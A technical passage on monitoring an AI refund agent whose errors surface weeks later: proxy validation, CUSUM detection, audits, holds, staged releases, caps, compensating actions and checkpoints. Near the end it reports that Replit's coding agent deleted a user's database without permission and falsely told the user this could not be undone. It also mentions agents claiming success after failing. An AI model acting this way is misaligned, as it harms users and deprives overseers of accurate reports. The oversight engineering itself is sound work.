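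One day of matured cases is too small a sample. With ten wrong refunds, an observed catch rate of 60% has a margin of error of about 30 percentage points, which falls to about 6 points with a month's 300 wrong refunds. The retailer should also make the comparison separately for each version of the agent, since a proxy may work for one version but not another, and an average over both could hide the failure.

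*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) reports a check of this kind for a company that chose which customers to target. Once the researchers had 18 months of revenue data, they compared it with earlier predictions from a surrogate index, which weights early data by how well they predict the late outcome. From the second month on, the researchers could not distinguish the index's estimates of the effect from those based on the true 18-month figures. But choosing customers directly by their revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably improve on what the company was already doing.

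Following up on flags can make the proxy look less accurate than it is, and more so when the follow-up works well. If a worker phones a flagged customer and persuades her to send the shoes back, the refund is eventually recorded as correct and the flag looks like a false alarm. The retailer can avoid this by not following up on a small random share of flagged refunds and measuring the proxy on those, though it will lose some money it could have recovered.

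Comparing many versions of the agent introduces another error, which Sigerson and colleagues describe for online experiments. Suppose twenty versions are equally good, but some happen to serve more dishonest customers in their trials. Those versions will get more flags and more wrong refunds, so the flags will seem to predict which versions are bad. A remedy is to split each version's customers randomly in half, then count the flags in one half and the wrong refunds in the other. Chance differences between customers then don't affect both counts, so only real differences between versions produce a correlation.

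The workshop's participants agreed that nobody can validate a proxy without some experiments that run long enough to show the true outcome. They also warned that old results become less reliable as the product changes. The retailer therefore needs to keep inspecting parcels and matching them to flags even after it has validated the flag, because the next version of the agent may change what a flag means. It will also rely on each day's flags for 23 days before the inspections can show whether they still predicted the outcome.

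## How does delay slow the detection of a rising error rate?

Suppose the supplier of the refund agent's language model updates the model, and the share of wrong refunds rises from 1% to 5%. A single wrong refund doesn't reveal the change, because the agent also granted wrong refunds before the update. To detect the increase, the retailer must count errors among refunds whose outcomes it knows. How soon it detects the increase depends on how many outcomes it needs and how long they take to arrive.

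### Which outcomes the retailer can count

A label is the answer, right or wrong, that an outcome signal or an audit gives for an action. Prati and de Faria use an observation mask to describe which labels an operator has at time t. It is the formula from the opening section, with a separate delay for each action k:

O(k, t) = [k + Δₖ ≤ t] × Aₖ

*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) treats a label that never arrives as one with an infinite delay. It is more useful here to keep the delay Δₖ separate from Aₖ, which is 0 if nobody ever supplies a label, because the reason a label is missing determines how its absence biases the error rate.

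With a constant delay of 30 days, the error rate is out of date but not biased.

If delays vary randomly and don't depend on whether the refund was right, the labels are still a fair sample of past refunds, but an abrupt change in the error rate looks gradual. Suppose delays follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 30 days, so every outstanding label has the same chance of arriving on any given day. Of the labels that arrive ten days after the model update, only 28% concern refunds granted since the update, so the error rate among them is 2.1% instead of 5%.

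The measured error rate is biased when the delay depends on the outcome. Suppose the retailer learns after 12 days that a refund was right, but only after 30 days that one was wrong. Of the refunds granted in the past 60 days, it then has labels for 47,520 right ones and 300 wrong ones, so the error rate appears to be 0.63% instead of 1%. The retailer can avoid this bias by counting only refunds that are at least 30 days old.

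Refunds that a gate stops never get a label, so counting older refunds doesn't help with them. Suppose the retailer uses the stricter gate described earlier, which stops 8 of each day's 10 wrong refunds, and lets a random 10% of the stopped refunds go ahead. On average it will find 0.8 wrong refunds a day among them, plus the 2 that the gate missed. The gate then appears to catch 0.8 / 2.8 = 29% of wrong refunds, when it actually catches 80%. To correct this, the retailer can count each released refund ten times, since it represents ten stopped ones, which gives 8 / (8 + 2) = 80%. This method, called inverse-propensity weighting, requires knowing the true chance of release. In a simulation by Prati and de Faria where that chance depended on the outcome and the weights ignored this, the estimated catch rate was 23 points too high.

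The same gap can occur when a company decides whether to release a new version of its agent. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, considers a team that uses offline tests to decide whether to release a change, drop it or try it in an experiment on users. Only the experiments show how a change affects users. If high test scores stopped leading to more resolved support tickets, the team might release a series of useless changes while its remaining experiments looked the same as before. Schultzberg proposes picking a random share of the changes that the team would have released and testing them in an experiment first.

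A random audit avoids these biases because it selects cases regardless of the agent's decision or the outcome, but it produces fewer labels.

The mask applies equally to agents because it describes only when labels arrive and whether anyone supplies them. Prati and de Faria's measurements on classifiers are harder to transfer to agents. An agent might refund the right amount to the wrong card, so the retailer must first define what counts as an error. An agent's actions may also affect one another. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that monitoring should account for this by looking for changes in how each measurement depends on earlier ones.

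### How the CUSUM detector works

CUSUM (cumulative sum), which E. S. Page published in 1954, is a standard method for detecting a change in a stream of data. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) already applies it to how surprising the events within an agent's run are, rather than to late outcomes.

1. Choose the normal error rate, 1%, and the rate to be detected, 5%.
2. Start with a score of zero.
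3. For each label, add the logarithm of how much more likely that label is at 5% than at 1%.
4. If the score falls below zero, reset it to zero.
5. Raise an alarm when the score reaches a threshold.

A wrong refund adds ln(0.05/0.01) = 1.61 and a right one adds ln(0.95/0.99) = −0.041, so one wrong refund outweighs 39 right ones. At the normal rate the score keeps falling back to zero. After the change it rises by an average per refund of

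D = 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.01) + 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.99) ≈ 0.0413

This quantity is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how easily data can distinguish one error rate from the other. According to *Quickest Change Detection* (2012), a threshold of ln γ ensures that the average number of cases between false alarms is at least γ. If the retailer accepts one false alarm per 100,000 cases, the threshold is 11.5, and the score takes about this many cases to reach it:

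ln γ / D = 11.5 / 0.0413 ≈ 279

Those 279 refunds contain about 14 errors, where the retailer would normally expect 3. The formula is a first-order approximation whose relative error shrinks as false alarms become rarer. The threshold is conservative, so a retailer that tuned it by simulation could probably detect the change somewhat sooner.

A better algorithm would not help much. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026) credits George Moustakides with showing that CUSUM has the shortest worst-case average delay for a given rate of false alarms. Accepting ten times as many false alarms would not help much either, since the retailer would still need 223 cases.

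### What a 30-day delay costs

At 1,000 refunds a day, the agent handles 279 cases in just over a quarter of a day. If labels arrived immediately, the retailer would detect the change the same day, after about 11 extra wrong refunds. With labels 30 days late, the alarm comes after 30.3 days. By then the agent has granted about 1,200 more wrong refunds than it would have at the old rate, and these extra refunds cost about $240,000.

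Now suppose a courier collects the goods for a random 5% of refunds on the day of payment, and a worker inspects them immediately. This gives 50 labels a day, so 279 labels take 5.6 days and the extra wrong refunds fall to about 220. The retailer saves almost $200,000, but it must pay for 50 audits a day even in months when the error rate doesn't change.

A small shop that grants 20 refunds a day needs 14 days to accumulate 279 refunds. If it waits for the parcels, it detects the change after 44 days. Auditing every refund the same day would reduce this to 14 days, but auditing only 5% would yield one label a day and take 279 days.

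The size of the change matters as well. *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) points out that the delay is inversely proportional to the divergence, so faint changes take much longer to detect. For the larger retailer, with a detector set for each change:

| Error rate rises from 1% to | Labels needed | Days until alarm, all outcomes after 30 days | Extra wrong refunds | Days until alarm, 5% same-day audit | Extra wrong refunds |
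|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2,940 | 33 | 330 | 59 | 590 |
| 3% | 875 | 31 | 620 | 17 | 350 |
| 5% | 279 | 30 | 1,200 | 5.6 | 220 |
| 10% | 80 | 30 | 2,700 | 1.6 | 140 |

The retailer has reason to use both the audit and the late outcomes. The audit detects large changes much sooner, but the late outcomes show a rise to 2% sooner because there are twenty times as many of them.

These figures assume that the audit is always right. If it finds only 60% of wrong refunds but never marks a right one as wrong, the retailer needs 468 audits, or 9.4 days. If it also marks 2% of right refunds as wrong, the apparent error rate rises only from 2.6% to 4.9%. Detection then takes about 1,350 audits, or 27 days, and the audit loses almost all of its advantage over waiting. Most of the added delay comes from right refunds marked as wrong, because right refunds far outnumber wrong ones.

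The calculation also assumes that the error rate jumps from one known value to another. If the retailer sets its detector for an error rate of 5%, the score tends to rise only when more than about 2.5% of refunds are wrong. If the error rate rose to only 2%, the score would still tend to fall, and an alarm could take months. Setting the detector for the smallest increase that matters is therefore safer, although it will detect large increases more slowly.

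The assumption that errors are independent is the least realistic. Eight wrong refunds in a row raise an alarm, and a single fraud ring could cause them without any change in the agent. Prati and de Faria tested related detectors, with thresholds set to give a false alarm in 5% of runs on shuffled data. On the same electricity and airline data in their original order, the detectors gave false alarms in 68% to 99% of runs. Part of the increase came from real changes in the data, and the experiment couldn't separate their effect from that of dependence between cases.

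### Auditing more when there is suspicion

The retailer doesn't have to audit at a constant rate. Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, considers a monitor that may label only a share b of cases on average while the error rate is acceptable. The budget does not apply after a harmful change, so the monitor can label everything once it has grounds for suspicion. Cao proves that a monitor which decides when to ask for labels from its earlier labels alone needs, to first order, at least

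ln γ / D + 1/b

cases to detect the change. The extra term is the wait for the next label. With b = 5%, the bound is 279 + 20 = 299 refunds, or less than a third of a day, compared with 5.6 days for the constant audit. It is a lower limit, and whether any rule reaches it is still unknown.

A simple rule gets much of the benefit. The retailer audits 5% of refunds until it finds a wrong one, then audits every refund until the CUSUM score returns to zero or reaches the threshold. After the error rate rises to 5%, the audits find the first error after an average of 400 refunds. About one time in five, the score then returns to zero without reaching the threshold. Otherwise, it reaches the threshold after about 230 more refunds. Overall, the alarm comes after roughly 750 refunds, with about 30 extra errors instead of 220. In normal months, the rule would require about 80 audits a day instead of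 50. The practical difficulty is that the courier would need enough capacity to collect every order for hours at a time.

The monitor can also use information available without an audit, such as a change in the kinds of request the agent receives. Such a change is a reason to audit but doesn't show that anything is wrong. In Cao's example from income data, inputs from Washington, D.C., and South Dakota differed from those in California by similar amounts. The model's error rate fell from 17.1% to 14.9% in Washington, D.C., but rose to 27.8% in South Dakota. A monitor that increased its labelling whenever the inputs changed detected harmful changes quickly, but it requested almost every label after harmless ones. The retailer might have this problem each January, when customers return Christmas presents.

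Auditing the most suspicious refunds would find more errors than auditing a random sample of the same size. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested a detector that ranks runs by the risk that an agent claimed success when it had failed. Reviewing the 5% of runs it ranked riskiest would have found 51% of these false successes, compared with 6% when a language model did the ranking and 5% on average for a random sample.

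But a ranked sample doesn't reveal the overall error rate, because its cases aren't typical. If the model update introduces errors that the detector ranks as safe, the number of errors found may not change. A retailer that audits 50 refunds a day could choose some suspicious ones to recover money and the rest at random, but the CUSUM calculation could use only the random ones.

### How far back a window must reach

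A dashboard that shows the error rate for the last seven days would be empty at this retailer, because none of those refunds has a label yet. Prati and de Faria calculate how long a window must be to have a good chance of including at least one labelled error:

W ≥ Δ + ln(1/δ) / (−ln(1 − pb))

Here W is the length of the window and Δ is the constant delay, both counted in cases. p is the share of cases that are wrong, b is the share chosen at random to receive a label, and δ is the accepted risk that the window contains no labelled error.

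For the retailer, Δ is 30,000 refunds and p is 1%. With δ = 5% and a label for every refund, the second term is about 298 and the window must cover about 30,300 refunds. If the warehouse inspects only a random 5% of refunds, the second term grows to about 5,990 and the window to about 36,000. Windows of these sizes make at least one labelled error likely, but estimating the error rate accurately takes many more labelled errors.

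A shorter window may contain no labelled errors. The share of errors that the gate caught is then 0/0, which some software reports as 0 and some as 1. The gate therefore appears to have caught no errors or all of them, when the retailer has no data.

The rule also assumes that errors arrive independently. Prati and de Faria simulated rare events that came in bursts and made up about 8% of cases. In their simulation, 57.6% of 60-case windows contained no events, compared with fewer than 1% under the formula for independent events.

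### Estimating errors from incomplete reports

The retailer may not have to wait until every outcome is known. Suppose that wrong refunds now come to light at different times, with exponential delays averaging 30 days. The share that has surfaced s days after payment is then

F(s) = 1 − e^(−s/30)

which is 28% after ten days. If the retailer granted 5,000 refunds during a one-day sale and has 14 reports of errors ten days later, it can estimate that the total is 14 / 0.283 ≈ 49, or about 1%. With only 14 reports, chance alone makes anything from 27 to 83 errors plausible.

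When refunds differ in age, the retailer estimates the error rate by dividing the number of reports by the sum of F(s) over all the refunds. At 1,000 refunds a day, the 30,000 refunds from the past 30 days count as about 11,000 with known outcomes, so 110 reports would give an estimated error rate of 1%.

This method is weak because it estimates F(s) from old errors. Suppose the updated model makes twice as many errors, 100 among the 5,000 refunds, but they are harder to notice and take an average of 60 days to surface. The retailer still uses the old 30-day average.

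| Days since payment | Reports if there are 50 errors of the old kind | Reports if there are 100 slower errors | Estimated total for the slower errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14 | 15 | 54 |
| 30 | 32 | 39 | 62 |
| 60 | 43 | 63 | 73 |
| 90 | 48 | 78 | 82 |

On day ten, the doubled error rate has produced only one extra report, and the estimate of 54 looks reassuring. More careful arithmetic wouldn't help, because the number of reports depends on the number of errors multiplied by the share that has surfaced, so many errors that surface slowly can produce the same count as a few that surface quickly. The increase in reports could still be due to chance on day 30 and becomes clear only around day 60.

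If the estimate for a batch of refunds keeps rising as the batch gets older, F(s) may be wrong. With a correct F(s), the estimate would vary by chance but not trend upwards. A same-day random audit would reveal the problem sooner, because it doesn't depend on how quickly errors surface by themselves.

Delay does less harm when it doesn't depend on the outcome. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) studies a monitor for systems that retrieve documents for language models, and proves that such delay slows detection but leaves the monitor's statistical guarantee intact, provided the monitor processes labels in the order they arrive. The proof would not cover the retailer here, because the retailer's new errors take longer to surface than correct refunds take to be confirmed.

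### Filling in the missing labels

A system can also use pending cases by estimating their missing labels. In Prati and de Faria's method, a model gives each case a probability of being wrong, and the running error total includes that probability until the label arrives. A refund with a 3% chance of being wrong adds 0.03 to the total. If it turns out to be wrong, the system replaces that 0.03 with 1.

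This works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 3% of the cases given a 3% chance of being wrong are wrong. Prati and de Faria calibrate the model's scores on cases whose labels have arrived and update the calibration as more labels arrive. The stand-in is also a proxy, so it must meet the previous section's conditions for a valid proxy.

Tests of the method used real records of 284,807 card transactions and 148,517 network connections, with simulated gaps in the labels. The system had labels for everything the model approved but for only a random 10% of what it flagged. The table shows the error, in percentage points, in the estimated share of frauds or attacks that the model caught.

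| Data | Delay | Using available labels only | Weighting audited cases | Calibrated stand-ins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card fraud | None | −42.6 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Card fraud | Random | −41.6 | −0.4 | −14.0 |
| Network attacks | None | −23.5 | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| Network attacks | Random | −24.8 | 0.0 | −0.4 |

The stand-ins removed almost all of the bias in three of the four cases and about two-thirds of it in the fourth. They did less well on other measures. For network attacks, the estimated share of flagged connections that were attacks was about 9 percentage points too low. In one run the researchers examined, the stand-ins gave the unlabelled flagged connections an average 86% chance of being attacks, when the true share was 96%.

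Without calibration, the method can produce badly wrong estimates. In one run on the card data, the researchers used the model's raw scores in place of the missing labels. They estimated a combined measure of precision and recall at 0.95, when its true value was 0.01. The model had flagged every transaction with a missing label, so its scores for those transactions were bound to agree with its flags. A retailer would make the same mistake if it filled in missing outcomes with the refund agent's confidence in its own decisions.

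Weighting the audited cases was more accurate in these tests, but it used the exact audit probabilities, which the researchers knew because they had simulated the audit. A retailer that draws its own random sample would know them too. Weighting becomes unreliable when there are very few errors to count. In a smaller simulation, its estimates were typically off by about 14 points, compared with 3 for the stand-ins.

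Stand-ins are better for estimating a stable error rate than for detecting a sudden change. The retailer can calibrate them only on refunds that are at least 30 days old. If the model update causes errors that don't change the scores, the error rate estimated from the stand-ins will stay at 1% until the first labels from after the update arrive.

### When no severe error has appeared

Some errors are so rare that the retailer has never seen one, such as the agent sending a $50,000 refund to a hijacked account. Even if n matured cases contain no such error, its true rate p could still be above zero. The probability of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so the retailer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n. This is the window rule solved for p with δ = 5%, since ln(1/0.05) is almost exactly 3.

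Suppose the agent has worked for 60 days without a known severe error. It has granted 60,000 refunds, but only 30,000 have matured, so the bound is 3/30,000, or one in 10,000. At 1,000 refunds a day, the agent could be making a severe error as often as every ten days. Including the pending refunds would halve the calculated bound, but they provide no evidence yet because an error among them would not have surfaced.

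To establish that its severe-error rate is below one in a million, the retailer would need 3 million matured refunds without a severe error, which would take more than eight years. A 5% audit produces only 50 labels a day, so after a month of audits with no severe errors, the retailer could conclude only that the rate is below one in 500.

The bound also assumes that cases are independent and that the agent stays the same. If the supplier updates the model, refunds granted by the old version are weak evidence of the new version's error rate, and the retailer has to start counting again. For the first 30 days after an update, n is zero and the late outcomes provide no bound.

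## Can an action be held, staged or undone until its outcome is known?

The retailer pays each refund immediately and learns 30 days later whether it was wrong. It could instead hold the payment until it knows more, limit how many paid refunds are unconfirmed at any time, or pay and take the money back if the refund turns out to be wrong.

### How long to hold a refund

The simplest hold is to pay only after the 30 days. Suppose each day of waiting costs the retailer $0.02 per refund, about what $200 earns in a day at 3.65% annual interest. Holding one day's 1,000 refunds for 30 days then costs $600 and prevents ten wrong payments totaling $2,000.

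The choice is harder if errors come to light at different times and nothing ever confirms that a refund was right. The retailer must then decide when to stop waiting and pay. Let p be the probability that a refund is wrong, L the loss if the retailer pays it anyway, and c the daily cost of waiting. F(h) is the share of errors that surface within h days, and f(h) is the share surfacing per day at that point. If the retailer holds every refund for h days and cancels those that turn out to be wrong, the average cost per refund is about

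c × h + p × L × (1 − F(h))

One more day of waiting adds c to the first term and takes p × L × f(h) off the second. The retailer should therefore keep waiting as long as

p × L × f(h) > c

With exponential delays averaging 30 days, f(h) is e^(−h/30)/30. If p = 1%, L = $200 and c = $0.02, the two sides are equal when e^(−h/30) = 0.3, so the best hold is 30 × ln(1/0.3), or about 36 days. By then 70% of the errors have come to light, and the retailer pays out the other 30%. The average cost per refund falls from $2.00 to $1.32, made up of $0.72 for waiting and $0.60 for missed errors. At 1,000 refunds a day, that saves about $680 daily.

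The best hold length depends heavily on the cost of waiting. If impatient customers add $1 to that cost per month of delay, the best hold drops to about 7 days and catches only 20% of errors. Above $0.067 a day, the retailer should pay immediately.

How long to hold a refund also depends on how likely it is to be wrong. If a gate can estimate that risk, it should hold a refund with a 5% chance of being wrong for 84 days, although the law or the customer's patience may well set a shorter limit. It should release any refund with a risk below 0.3% at once. Most customers would then get their refunds without waiting, and the retailer would still hold the refunds that cause most of its losses.

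The rule works only if f(h) falls over time, as it does for exponential delays. If every error surfaces on exactly day 30, f(h) is zero until then, so a retailer following the rule would pay immediately, even though holding for 30 days costs $0.60 and saves $2. In such cases the retailer has to compare the total cost of each possible hold.

### When waiting reveals nothing

Holding an action helps only if the evidence can arrive while the action is held. For example, a retailer can hold a refund until it has checked the returned parcel, because the customer can post the parcel before getting the money.

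Some of the same agent's errors don't meet this condition. Suppose it sends a refund to the wrong card. The customer would complain if the money didn't arrive, but they don't expect it during a hold, so even a year-long hold wouldn't reveal the error. Similarly, a lender can't observe repayment until it has lent the money. The same is true of a code change if its faults appear only when people use the program or build on it. In all these cases f(h) is zero for as long as the hold lasts, so the hold only delays the action.

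A hold also widens the gap between evaluation and execution described in the opening section, so the retailer should recheck the order and any bank dispute just before paying.

### Holding actions until the run is complete

Software for agents already holds some actions, but usually for seconds or minutes. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car and then sends a confirmation email. The system makes the bookings straight away because it can cancel them, but it holds the email and tells the agent that the email is queued. If the flight booking fails, the system cancels the hotel and the car and discards the email. If everything succeeds and no earlier work on the same bookings is still in progress, it sends the email.

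The team tested Atomix on retail tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, while making 30% of tool calls go wrong. Some calls failed before running, and others took effect but their replies were lost. Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks (57%) without leaving duplicates or half-finished changes. Restoring a checkpoint, a saved copy of the agent's state, and replaying the work from there completed 16 tasks. The other recovery methods completed 0% to 7%.

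The two methods differ more on actions that cannot be undone. In a separate test, Atomix released none of the 500 emails that should not have gone out and all 500 that should have. By the 3/n rule from the previous section, zero wrong releases in 500 is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.6%. The result also depends on a developer correctly labelling the email tool as irreversible, because the email goes out at once if the label is wrong.

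Atomix checks only that a run is complete and free of conflicts, though the operator can attach a separate check for whether the run's actions were right. If the refund agent paid a customer and then failed to create a return label, Atomix could stop the payment. A refund for a parcel containing a brick would pass, because no step would fail.

A person can provide the separate check. IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* describes an agent that files job reports for a cleaning company and might overwrite a good record with a bad one. A consultant added a second agent that puts new records into a temporary store, where an employee can review them and undo mistakes. This works for errors that an employee can see in the record itself.

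### Releasing a new version gradually

If evidence appears only after actions take effect, the retailer can let a few take effect first. Software teams call this a staged or canary release. The retailer lets the new version of its agent handle a small random share of refunds, watches the results for a set period, and increases the share only if the error rate stays acceptable.

The model update from the previous section raises the rate of wrong refunds from 1% to 5%. The detector needs 279 refunds with known outcomes, and each outcome arrives 30 days after payment. If the updated model handles only a small share of refunds, collecting those 279 takes longer, but far fewer customers are exposed in the meantime.

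| Share given to the new version | Refunds a day | Days until alarm | Extra wrong refunds | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 58 | 23 | $4,600 |
| 5% | 50 | 36 | 71 | $14,000 |
| 25% | 250 | 31 | 310 | $62,000 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 30 | 1,200 | $240,000 |

About 11 of the extra errors in each row are unavoidable, because the detector needs them to raise the alarm. The rest occur during the 30 days when no outcomes are known, and their number is proportional to the share. A 5% stage therefore avoids about 94% of the loss and delays the alarm by only five or six days.

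A staged release also delays good versions. If the new version would have halved the error rate, keeping it at 5% for 36 days allows about 170 wrong refunds, costing $34,000, that a full release would have prevented. If the retailer goes from 5% to 25% before a full release, with a complete observation period at each stage, the process takes more than two months, and the supplier may have updated the model again by then. The retailer also has to keep using the old model during the test, which the supplier may not allow.

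A shorter observation period lets slow errors through, though retailers will be tempted to use one. If every error took exactly 30 days to surface, a 14-day period would show no errors from any version, however bad. A short period can be just as misleading when delays vary. In 14 days at a 5% share, the new version grants 700 refunds. The old version would get 7 of these wrong, and with delays averaging 30 days, about 1.4 of those errors would surface within the period. Suppose the new version gets 35 wrong, mostly by paying the wrong card, and these errors take 180 days on average to surface. About 1.3 would surface within the period, so the new version would look slightly better than the old one despite making five times as many errors.

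A longer period helps only if the retailer has some idea of how long errors could take to appear. Otherwise it needs to audit the new version's refunds early, which works if an auditor can recognise the errors by then.

Some problems also don't appear in a small release. Dishonest customers may need weeks to discover that the new version is easier to fool, and they have little chance to do so while it handles only one refund in twenty.

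### Capping unverified actions

A cap limits how much can go wrong before anyone knows. The retailer's 30,000 pending refunds are worth $6 million, and a rise in the error rate from 1% to 5% would increase the value of the wrong ones from $60,000 to $300,000. The number pending depends on volume and delay:

pending actions = actions per day × outcome delay in days

If the retailer allows at most $1.5 million in pending refunds, the agent can grant only 250 a day, and the remaining requests must wait or go to a person. Faster inspections that shortened the delay to 15 days would let the agent grant 500 a day under the same cap.

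A cap needs no outcome signals, so it can limit some failures before their outcomes are known. Suppose the limit is 33,000 pending refunds, and a fault makes the agent grant 10,000 a day while 1,000 old ones mature daily. The agent reaches the limit after a third of a day. But if the error rate rises from 1% to 5% and the volume stays the same, the agent never reaches the limit, and the retailer has to rely on a detector.

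The retailer could also cap pending refunds per customer. A limit of one would barely affect most honest customers. Someone who sends back a brick would get one $200 refund and no more until the warehouse had opened the parcel, unless they created another account.

A spending cap can fail if the agent's software crashes after it sends a payment but before it receives the reply. When the software restarts, it has no record of whether the payment went through. If it treats the money as unspent, each such crash allows the agent to exceed the cap. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) proposes keeping these uncertain payments charged to the budget throughout recovery. However, a payment that never went out may then use up part of the budget until someone clears it.

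### What can be undone

Holding and staging reduce the number of wrong actions but don't eliminate them. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts an agent's actions into four classes by how reversible they are.

| Class | Definition | Example from the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | Changes nothing outside the agent | Looking up an order |
| Reversible | Another action restores the earlier state exactly | Marking an order as "return expected" |
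| Compensable | Another action makes the result acceptable, at a cost | Sending a customer the wrong instructions, then a correction |
| Irreversible | No such action exists, or it costs too much | Paying someone who has since closed their account |

The name "idempotent" is a little confusing, since programmers normally use it for an action that has no further effect when repeated, even if it changed something the first time.

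Zhai and colleagues class a settled payment as irreversible, but the retailer may be able to charge the customer's card again, which would make the payment compensable. An action's class can also change over time. A retailer may be able to cancel a payment before the bank settles it and reclaim it for some time afterwards, but not once the customer has closed the account. If the outcome takes 30 days to arrive, a reversible action may therefore become irreversible before anybody knows it was wrong.

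Their main argument is that better planning can't remove the cost of undoing an action. An operator can reduce that cost only by changing the tools or the order of steps, for example by adding a cancellation function or leaving the payment until last. This follows from the definitions, so it doesn't need experimental support, and it gives the operator a reason to work on tools as well as models.

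The accompanying experiment used simulated tasks, such as planning an event, in which the user changed their mind during a run and contradicted something the agent had already done. One method undid everything and started again, discarding an average of 11.41 completed actions per run. Another went back only to the earliest action that conflicted with the new request, and discarded an average of 0.78. A judge model rated the results about equally, at 3.17 and 3.07 out of 5. Carrying on without undoing anything scored 2.78, so undoing helped only modestly. All the tools were simulated and labelled in advance with the right class, and the user always contradicted an action that the agent could compensate for.

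An operator can also use such classes to block actions. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) had a person list, for each tool, which other tools could reverse or offset its effects. Before each call that would change something, a gate searches the list for a way to do this and scores it from 0 to 1. The gate blocks the call if it finds none or if the score is below 0.80.

Kang and colleagues tested the gate with six agent models on the three τ²-bench domains. Average reward, which measures task success, rose in 8 of the 18 combinations. It rose for four of the six models on airline tasks, but fell for five of the six on retail tasks and more than halved for the two that had done best there. Reward doesn't measure prevented harm, as they point out, so the gate may also have stopped some damaging calls. Still, a strict rule against irreversible actions seems badly suited to an agent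 whose job is to take them. For example, the gate would block every refund if the retailer counted payments as irreversible.

### Sagas and compensating actions

Database researchers met a similar problem in the 1980s with operations too long to treat as a single unit. According to Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga in 1987 as a solution. A saga splits a long operation into steps T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ, each of which takes effect by itself and has a compensating action C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ. If step Tⱼ fails, the system runs

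Cⱼ₋₁, …, C₂, C₁

in reverse order, because later steps may depend on earlier ones. The refund agent might mark the order as returned, create a return label and then pay. If the payment fails, the system cancels the label and removes the mark. A saga doesn't hide the intermediate steps, so a customer could print the label before the system cancels it.

A saga starts its compensating actions when a step fails. No step fails when a refund is wrong, so the saga finishes normally, and the warehouse has to trigger the compensating actions 30 days later. This works only if the retailer has kept the details of each step and can still carry out those actions.

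Compensation also needs good enough evidence, because it can do harm if the original action was right. Suppose the retailer charges a customer's card again whenever the seven-day flag from the earlier section comes up. About 11% of flagged refunds are wrong, so even if every charge succeeds, each recovers only about $22 on average. The policy is worthwhile only if charging an honest customer by mistake costs the retailer less than about $24, which seems unlikely if the customer might never shop there again. The same charge is much easier to justify after a worker has opened the parcel.

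Recent systems for agents apply these ideas in different ways:

- Chang and Geng's SagaLLM pairs every operation with a compensating action and records which operations depend on which. When one fails, it follows these links to work out what else to undo.
- STRATUS repairs faults in cloud software. As Kang and colleagues describe it, the system makes changes in limited batches, and an undo agent keeps a list of them. If a measure of the fault's severity gets worse, the undo agent reverses the batch.
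- Fokou (2026), in *PARALLAX*, saves a copy of any file, setting or database entry before an agent overwrites or deletes it. He notes that this may not help with effects on other organisations' systems, such as sent emails, and recommends human approval for those.
- Sun, Wang and Li (2026), in *Agentic Transaction*, have a data-analysis agent work in short cycles of exploring, executing and checking. The results of a cycle become part of the agent's workspace and memory only if they pass the check.

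STRATUS suits cloud operations because an operator can see within minutes whether a repair has made things worse. The retailer has no measure of severity that would show a wrong refund so quickly.

Sun and colleagues report the clearest gains. On 104 data-analysis tasks, their agent scored 74.6%, compared with 64.0% for Claude Code using the same language model. With a stronger model, the gap narrowed to about three points. In one group of tasks, letting failed steps affect the workspace and memory lowered the score from 90.0% to 78.3%. Discarding failed work therefore seems to improve an agent's reasoning as well as keep its files tidy. But the agent works only in files that the system controls, and the check tests whether the evidence supports a result, not what happens after someone uses it.

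Tools for undoing effects on the outside world are much rarer. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions. Of these, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information and only 27 offered any form of rollback. Some of those 27 only restore an agent's own memory or reverse part of a workflow, so even fewer can undo an external effect such as a payment. The survey isn't exhaustive, and it counts research papers rather than products. Payment companies, for example, have long had procedures for returning money, whether or not an agent made the payment.

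### What restoring an agent leaves unchanged

Restoring a checkpoint works well when the damage is inside the saved system. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a user's database without permission. IT Brew reports that Replit used checkpoints to reverse the deletion, even though the agent had told the user this was impossible. So an operator shouldn't rely on an agent's own account of what it can undo. In the same article, a manager at Rubrik, which sells a rollback tool for agents, says that bank transfers and other actions outside a company's control are harder to reverse.

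If the retailer restores the refund agent to its state before a payment, the customer still has the $200, but the agent has no record of paying and may pay again. Payment systems often prevent duplicates by attaching an identifier to each request and ignoring a second request with the same identifier. This works for ordinary software, which repeats its request exactly. A language model may write the request differently the second time, and *ACRFence* (2026) reports that such changes let repeated actions get past duplicate detection.

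Suppose the software computes the identifier from the full text of the request. The agent gives the reason as "shoes damaged" before the restore and "damaged shoes" after it. The identifiers differ, so the customer gets $400. The retailer can avoid this by computing the identifier from the order number and the item, which the agent doesn't write. It can also keep the list of completed payments outside the checkpoint, so restoring the agent doesn't erase it.

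Ding and colleagues point out that restoring an agent can bring back revoked permissions in the same way. A checkpoint from last week may still contain a permission that a supervisor withdrew yesterday, such as permission to refund more than $500.

A restore may also leave the cause of the error in place. The agent returns to the same information and instructions, so it may well form the same plan again. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this. A reviewing model decides whether the current attempt is still worth continuing. If it isn't, the system looks for the latest checkpoint at which the cause of the failure is absent, to keep as much good work as possible. It restores that checkpoint and gives the agent a summary of what it tried and why it failed.

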